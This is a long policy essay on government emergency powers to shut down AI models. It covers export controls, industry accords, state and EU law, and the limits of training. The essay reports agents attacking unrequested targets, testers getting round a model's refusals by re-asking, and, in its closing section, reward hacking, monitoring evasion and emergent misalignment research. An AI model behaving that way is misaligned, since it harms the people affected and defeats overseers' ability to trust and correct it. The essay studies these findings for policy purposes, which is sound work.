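One could read this episode as proof that the government needs no new power. The models were offline within five hours of the letter, Anthropic fixed the weakness that officials had complained about, and the controls were gone in 18 days. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, comes close to this view. It describes the department as using "the tools at its disposal" and notes that the department could still write more tailored controls. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios, so the order may also have made later ones less necessary.

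Anthropic resisted requests for hours on 12 June, then complied the same evening once it faced penalties. The timing shows that a legal order can work when persuasion has failed. But export law is a poor basis for such orders, partly because it is unclear whether it covers them.

Commerce relied on two provisions. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it notify a company that a particular export now needs a licence because of the military-intelligence risk. Both require an export, but a user of a hosted model such as Fable 5 never receives a copy of it. Mayer Brown points out that the department's export bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote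 access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, however, calls the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible" and suggests that the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon.

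No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next company to receive such a letter might challenge it in court, and a judge might suspend the order during a real emergency.

The department also faced few procedural requirements. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one. The department did not have to publish a finding, hear the company first or say what would get the controls lifted. Four House members had asked about these points on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They included Ted Lieu and Jay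 Obernolte, the lead sponsors of the two House bills on emergency orders. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require a secretary to answer most of the same questions before making an order final.

A more basic problem is that export law controls who receives a technology, whereas an emergency control has to deal with what a model is doing. If an American company's agent started breaking into other American companies, nobody would be exporting anything. The June order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals. As companies get better at this, export orders will become less effective as a way to shut a model down. Rozenshtein notes that such an order can even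 obstruct a repair by locking out foreign researchers the developer needs to fix the fault.

The June case is therefore a good argument for a properly designed power to issue emergency orders. It is a much weaker argument for a capability duty, because Anthropic could already switch its models off and did so the same evening. However, Anthropic only had to withdraw two hosted products from customers. Finding and stopping thousands of agents working inside its own network could be much harder.

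### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework stating the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that level.

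A company that kept this promise to stop would sometimes hold back a valuable product without a government order. But each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. In June, Anthropic believed that its safeguards had made Fable 5 about as risky as models already on the market, so it could have kept the Seoul promise and still refused to withdraw the model. Voluntary reporting on safety work has also been uneven. In the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators credited the major developers with voluntarily adopting frameworks but found that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

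The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is more detailed about checking and less so about stopping. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
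- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has any faults put right;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

A company that did all this conscientiously would be safer, and the first layer responds directly to the summer's hacking incidents. But none of the four layers commits a company to being able to shut a model down, telling the government when something goes wrong, or stopping if officials ask. If the external auditor found a dangerous fault, the duty to act on it would fall to the company's own directors. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company's audit could be much easier to pass than another's.

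Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), but no one can enforce it in court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies offer Anthropic's models through their cloud services and might have to help in a shutdown. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, so they can hardly object to legislation in principle.

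The administration also tests models before release under an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. After the Anthropic order, developers may not see this cooperation as fully voluntary. In August, officials met the main companies to clear up confusion about how Washington regulates frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules were not made public. Secrecy may be reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for the standard a company must meet, especially for smaller developers that were not at the meeting.

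### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 turns part of the Seoul promise into law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, secures its model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, including a summary of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These summaries are valuable because the public may not know that an internal model exists.

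The developer must also comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer wrote that it would suspend any model showing a certain dangerous ability, SB 53 would make that an enforceable duty. But the developer decides whether to make such a commitment, and it can remove it as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore have some reason to keep their promises vague.

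Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers only four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with model weights that injures or kills someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a loss of control that injures or kills someone; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Amazon's jailbreak was none of these. The office must review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to order the developer to do anything to the model.

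New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is much better than 15 days, but still slow for an emergency involving agents.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company's shutdown procedure exists only on paper, which a published framework would not reveal. But an annual audit is much too slow to help with an emergency already under way.

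All three laws would make an emergency order better informed, and publicity may shame a company into acting sooner. But if a developer reported a serious incident and then refused to switch the model off, the reporting duties alone would not let state officials force it to. They would have to look for a more general power, much as Commerce did in June.

### What the European Union can order

The EU's *AI Act* (2024) goes further by letting the European Commission tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate" (Article 93). If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from the most capable models and could affect the EU as a whole, the Commission can also demand measures to reduce it.

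The Commission would normally take several steps before this. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Before requesting a measure, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, but the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. Anthropic would have welcomed most of these steps in June.

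Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them or order a recall until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, but the long postponement was for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for these enforcement powers.

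A provider that defies the Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% is about 11 days' turnover, so a single fine might cost less than withdrawing its main product from Europe for a few months. The Act also has little on whether a company must be technically able to withdraw a model quickly. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn covers only the European market, so it could not make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 for customers in the United States or stop the company's own engineers in San Francisco from using it.

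## Why the duty is placed on developers

Lieu's bill, the FRONTIER Act, California's plan and the EU's AI Act all put the main duties on the company that trained the model. Lawmakers could instead have chosen a company that uses the model, such as a bank that decides which accounts its AI agent can reach, or a cloud company that owns the chips the agent runs on. Supporters of the proposals give five reasons for choosing the developer: it can stop the model, it encounters new dangers first, it has information outsiders can't see, it has too little reason to stop without being required to, and there are few enough developers to supervise.

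### Stopping a model everywhere at once

Suppose 10,000 businesses use agents that run on a hosted model, and an update to the model makes the agents delete customer files. Each business can disconnect its own agent once it notices the damage, but the developer can stop all the agents from one place, including those whose owners haven't noticed anything. Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can act when it withdrew two models in June.

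The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that a company that is the only holder of a model's weights can watch for misuse and improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness.

### Dangerous abilities come first to frontier models

The best recent evidence on this point comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers build for people or AI agents to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5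 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which imitates a research company with endpoint protection, a dedicated workstation for administrators and three separate network domains. The designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, with one further GPT-6 Astra run lost to an infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra,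 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' standard protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

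An attempt costs an attacker only $168, so the main obstacles are getting access to the model and getting past its safeguards, both of which the developer controls. Capabilities can also change quickly from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in another set. A regulator who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a poor idea of what GPT-6 Astra could do.

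Other models do catch up with those of frontier developers. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released in June, got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from the previous November. But frontier developers usually have models with dangerous abilities first, and a duty on them would apply from that point.

### Inside knowledge and a short list of companies

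When several developers called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied, "I don't see what you see in the lab." WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough. If someone in his position can't see what the laboratories have, a hospital or a cloud company certainly can't.

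A developer may use a new model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it. The developer knows which tests the model failed, how many attempts a fix took, and whether the model behaved differently when it seemed to recognise a test. This information would help someone decide whether to stop the model, but a government can use it only if the developer shares it. The developer's inside knowledge is therefore at least as strong a reason to require it to report and admit inspectors as to require it to keep a kill switch.

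Inspecting frontier developers is affordable because there are so few of them. A government could place 10 inspectors in each of the five American developers for the cost of 50 salaries, but it could not place even one in every business that uses their models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that just two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. With so few companies, inspectors who know the subject well enough will often have worked for one of them or hope to. Rotating inspectors between companies and paying them properly would help.

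### Who pays for an accident

A developer that knows about a danger and can stop it may still have a financial reason not to. In an example with invented figures, a developer sees signs that its agents are misbehaving, and pausing the model for a day to investigate would cost it $50 million. Keeping the model running that day would carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 billion in harm. The developer would bear a tenth of that harm through lawsuits, repairs and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

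The expected harm from not pausing is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million, while pausing costs $50 million. But the firm bears only $20 million of that expected harm, so it saves $30 million on average by not pausing. If it cares only about profit, it will not pause, even if everyone at the firm judges the risk correctly and wishes no one harm.

With the same figures, the firm would pause only if the chance of an accident were above 2.5%, because only then would its tenth of the expected harm exceed $50 million. If everyone's losses are counted, a pause is worthwhile above 0.25%. An emergency order would be most useful between those two levels, where a pause would benefit the public but not the firm.

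The size of the penalty also matters. In the example, the maximum fine of $20 million a day under Lieu's bill would raise the firm's expected cost of defying an order to $40 million, which is still less than the $50 million cost of pausing. The threat of a court injunction, or of prison under the FRONTIER Act, would probably deter the firm more than the fine.

The example leaves out customers' losses, which count against a pause. If losing the service for a day cost customers another $150 million, a pause would no longer be worth it even for society as a whole. A profit-seeking firm undercounts this loss too, except where customers would leave or sue. The incentive argument therefore supports having someone other than the developer weigh the losses on both sides, without assuming that stopping is always the safe choice.

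Liability law is a useful addition to emergency controls but a less reliable alternative for the largest accidents, which are the ones the bills are mainly about. Sacks told the developers that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. If courts made the firm in the example pay for more than a quarter of the harm, it would pause without being ordered to. But victims would first have to trace the damage to a particular model and show that the developer was legally responsible, and a company cannot pay out more than it is worth.

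Competition makes the problem worse because customers who leave during a pause may not return. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls a few unencumbered companies racing for market share "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He thinks the industry should not regulate itself, however sincere its leaders are.

### The September calls for a slowdown

Amodei (2026), one of those leaders, made much the same complaint about incentives on 12 September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial pressure can produce a "race to the bottom" and that companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face intrusion.

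The intrusion did little economic damage, but Amodei argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His company benefits when people think its technology is powerful. AISI's December results make the hacking part of his forecast more believable, but breaking into one small, isolated network is far short of controlling the internet.

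Amodei proposed three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

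Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Alberto reports that OpenAI followed. Amodei said he wanted to leave enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, but did not want to halt training.

Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among those who supported the idea or indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed the risks as overblown.

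President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it there. He conceded that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He also called the warnings "a hoax". He signed the voluntary accord with six of the companies sixteen days after first rejecting the slowdown.

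Sacks told the developers to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He was right that each company could act alone, and Anthropic later did so to some extent. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a delay in training on 30 November. Still, it is sensible to want a rule that binds everyone, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden while its rivals keep going and share the benefit of any accident it avoids.

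The September statements are useful evidence about incentives because the people who face those incentives said they were bad. The statements are not an endorsement of kill switches, because pacing would slow the development of new models but would not stop a model that is already dangerous.

### Copies that no developer can switch off

The most serious objection to relying on developers concerns open-weight models, because their developers can't switch off downloaded copies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the first day a public proprietary model had matched each major open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model became available. Several leading releases were two to six months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December, 93 days had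 passed since a public proprietary model first matched its score.

Other measurements give somewhat different gaps. AISI found that open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely explanation is that developers can train for tests they have seen, which would make the private tests a better guide. Raschka compares only public models, so the gap between open-weight models and the laboratories' best internal models may be longer than his figures suggest. Nobody estimates a gap of many years, though, and the NCSC expects open-weight models with roughly the hacking ability of the Astra models during 2027.

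A critic can therefore say that a shutdown law would control dangerous abilities for only a few months. This is largely correct for deliberate misuse. A criminal whom Anthropic has cut off can use an open-weight model that is a few months old, and its safety training will not stop him for long. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got around the refusals just by asking again.

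The objection is much weaker when the danger comes from a developer's own agents. If OpenAI's agents are attacking a hospital's network, stopping them ends that attack, even though Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro. When the danger is misuse, a delay of a few months is still worthwhile if defenders use it to repair the weaknesses that the newest models can find.

Lawmakers could try to prevent the release of dangerous weights. The last chance to control a dangerous open-weight model is before the developer publishes it, so requiring tests at that stage makes sense. A general ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade-press article, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter against restricting open models within days of the letter's publication in the summer. The article also reports that when Hugging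 Face was under attack, it asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, and it defended itself with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. An American ban would also not bind companies in China.

### Incumbents and China

Sacks said that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use rules to hold back newer ones. China's state-run *Global Times* similarly called the plan an attempt to restrain China through "regulatory monopolies". Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

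This suspicion is reasonable for pacing, because a newcomer could find it very hard to catch up if the leading companies agree on how fast everyone may improve. A duty to keep emergency controls would help incumbents much less, since a company that hosts its own model needs most of those controls anyway and Lieu's bill exempts smaller firms. Audits and safety plans are more of a burden, because a company with $600 million in revenue may need nearly as many compliance staff as one with $60 billion. That is a good reason to keep the paperwork short, but it doesn't justify letting the smaller company run a model it can't stop.

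Opponents also fear that regulation would let China take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress raced to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Amodei partly accepts the point. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as the American lead allows, because Chinese projects that did not slow down would otherwise pull ahead.

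Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that many common reasons for expecting China to overtake America are weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She warns that if no lead is ever large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of AI development.

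The gap may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as Washington restricts chip rentals and American companies make their models harder to copy.

An emergency order would usually delay AI development far less than a general slowdown. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and other American developers kept working throughout. The American lead is roughly three months by Raschka's measure, so losing 18 days is tolerable if the danger is real. Repeated orders, or an order with no end date, which Lieu's bill permits, could do more harm to the American position.

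Developers may lose customers more easily than their technical lead. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Washington's unpredictable handling of access to Fable and OpenAI's Sol was encouraging businesses to adopt Chinese open-weight models. A business that has lost its AI service without warning has a reason to prefer a model that no government can take away. An emergency power used carelessly could therefore move customers to models that nobody can stop. The best protection against this is to make orders rare, narrow and predictable.

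### Deployers and cloud providers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would give deployers, the organisations that put AI models to use, much more of the control. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which spread slowly as organisations worked out how to use them. They expect people to keep control by limiting what each system may do, monitoring it and adding automatic cut-outs.

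Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that a model often can't determine whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or an attempt to steal passwords. The developer sees the request but may not see the list of recipients or the false login page. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed further downstream, for instance in email filters, but they still hold developers responsible for preventing accidents.

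Deployers are surely better placed than developers to handle ordinary failures. A hospital knows that its agent can change a patient's dose, so it can require a pharmacist to approve every change. Anthropic may not know that the agent is in a hospital. If the agent makes a mistake, disconnecting it from the prescription system is quicker and less harmful than shutting down the model for everyone.

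Deployers can do less about a fault that appears in thousands of places at once, because each one sees only its own part of the problem. A criminal who deploys a model to break into networks will not restrain it. In the incidents that prompted the bills, AI companies and evaluators were running the agents in tests, so there was often no independent business that could have disconnected them. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is a good way to handle most AI failures, but emergency powers are for the few it would not catch.

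Cloud providers have a different advantage, because they can stop some copies that the developer can't reach. The most capable open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which lists a setup of 64 or more specialised chips for running Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most people who want to run such a model will have to rent the chips, and the owner can end the rental. People can run smaller models without renting chips, but those models are weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader.

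The US government already uses rules on chip owners to influence companies it could not otherwise regulate. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, the developer of GLM, reportedly delayed its releases. A shutdown duty on American developers would not have affected Zhipu.

A cloud provider normally knows very little about what its customers' models are doing. It can see that a customer is using 64 chips heavily, but an agent attacking a bank and an agent testing the bank's defences could look the same from outside. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect its customers' data, which hospitals and banks have good reasons to refuse. The provider's main remedy, cutting off a customer's machines, is also crude because it may stop the customer's payroll along with its AI agent. Some developers, including Google, own many of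 their data centres, so in their case the cloud provider and the developer are the same company.

A cloud provider is therefore better as a backup than as the first place to send an order. If one bank's agent misbehaves, the bank should disconnect it, but if the same fault appears at other businesses, the developer should restrict the model. Officials should turn to the cloud provider when the developer cannot or will not act, or when someone is running a downloaded copy that the developer cannot stop. For that to work in an emergency, the government would need to know in advance which data centres run the most capable models and whom to call at each one at any hour.

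## Why training does not settle how a model will behave

Emergency controls are worth having only if a model might do something serious that its developer did not foresee. People who call AI "unpredictable" may mean that a developer does not know what its next model will be *able* to do, what a finished model will *tend* to do with its abilities, or what the model will do in an untested setting or among other agents. The evidence and the remedy differ for each of these three claims. A developer can test for unknown abilities before releasing a model, but a model that passes tests for bad tendencies may still have them.

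### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

Some of AI development is surprisingly predictable. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers call its average prediction error the loss. As developers add computing power, data and weights in the right proportions, the loss falls along a curve known as a power law:

L = (C / c)^α

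Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations. Researchers estimate the constants c and α from smaller training runs, and α is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage, which would be about 11% if α were −0.05. The curve must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, but it has held over a very wide range. A developer can therefore train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a very expensive model before building it.

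But people buy or fear a model because of its skills, not its loss. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, pointed out that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes in particular skills. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The figure was 8% for a version with 13 billion weights and 80% for one with 175 billion. The team compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day.

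Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called such skills "emergent". Smaller models lack an emergent ability and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The worry for safety is that a dangerous skill might appear the same way addition did.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests. The addition test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability p^10, which is 11% if p is 0.80 and 60% if p is 0.95. An improvement of less than a fifth at each step therefore makes the model more than five times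 as likely to finish. At p = 0.50 it would finish about one time in a thousand, so a test with 100 questions would probably show no successes, even though the model gets half the steps right.

The evidence for this explanation is good. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported the result under a heading with the claim that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable".

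That goes too far, because a regulator cares about the whole task. An intruder who gets through eight of ten barriers has not stolen anything. By that measure, the jump from 11% to 60% is real. Schaeffer's work does offer a possible early warning, because someone who had watched the success rate per step climb towards 0.95 would not have been surprised by the jump. But that person would have needed to pick the right task in advance and break it into the right steps. Small errors in the forecast also compound over many steps. If the forecast for each step ranges from 0.93 to 0.97, the chance of completing ten steps is between 48% and 74%. For 32 steps, the length of AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, it is between 10% and 38%. Real steps aren't independent either, since an agent can retry a failed step, or lack one skill that every route requires.

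Later research has not settled how often such forecasts work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On others, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no trend. They allowed that better methods might overcome the problem, and all three later worked on *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a neural network to make the forecasts. Across 66 tasks, its average error in predicting a model's accuracy was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple power law described accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training data to model size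 stayed fixed.

These results are encouraging, but they concern ordinary benchmarks, and the largest model in the power-law study had only 17 billion weights. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some jumps survive a change of measure, for example where training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two distinct groups. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models trained with similar compute can also perform very differently because post-training brings out latent abilities.

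Forecasts of ability are imperfect but improving, and a developer can make up for much of the uncertainty by testing the finished model. That is how AISI learned that GPT-6 Astra could complete a range that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The main limitation is that by the time anyone can test a finished model, the developer has already built it and may be using it internally.

### Why a reward leaves tendencies open

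A model that can break into a network might never do so unless someone asks. Whether it would do so unprompted depends on its tendencies, which training settles less fully than one might expect.

Reinforcement learning scores what a model does on its training tasks. Many patterns of behaviour can get the same score on those tasks but differ elsewhere, so the developer can't tell from the score which one the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a simple case. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, but the coin was always in the same place during training, so learning to go to that place scored as well as learning to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, a failure that specialists call goal misgeneralisation.

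In that experiment, the score rewarded the right thing but the examples were too limited. Sometimes the score doesn't accurately measure what the developer wants. This leads to reward hacking, where a model completes a task in an unintended way that still earns a high score, such as a coding agent deleting failing tests. Models can also exploit flaws in human judgement. In another experiment that the report cites, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

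More capable systems seem to exploit such loopholes more often, presumably because finding them takes skill. Developers can close the loopholes they notice. But the report warns that penalising unwanted behaviour can also produce a model whose outputs evade the monitoring, which also avoids the penalty.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. The best-known evidence is an experiment first released in February 2025 and later published in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

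The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But its answers to questions unrelated to code also began to include claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, another copy of GPT-4o classified 20% of the answers as misaligned, meaning in conflict with what developers and users intend. The figure was zero for the original model and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same training.

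In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intention behind the answers matters.

The 20% figure is probably too high as a general estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In 5 of the 7 affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it and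 kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

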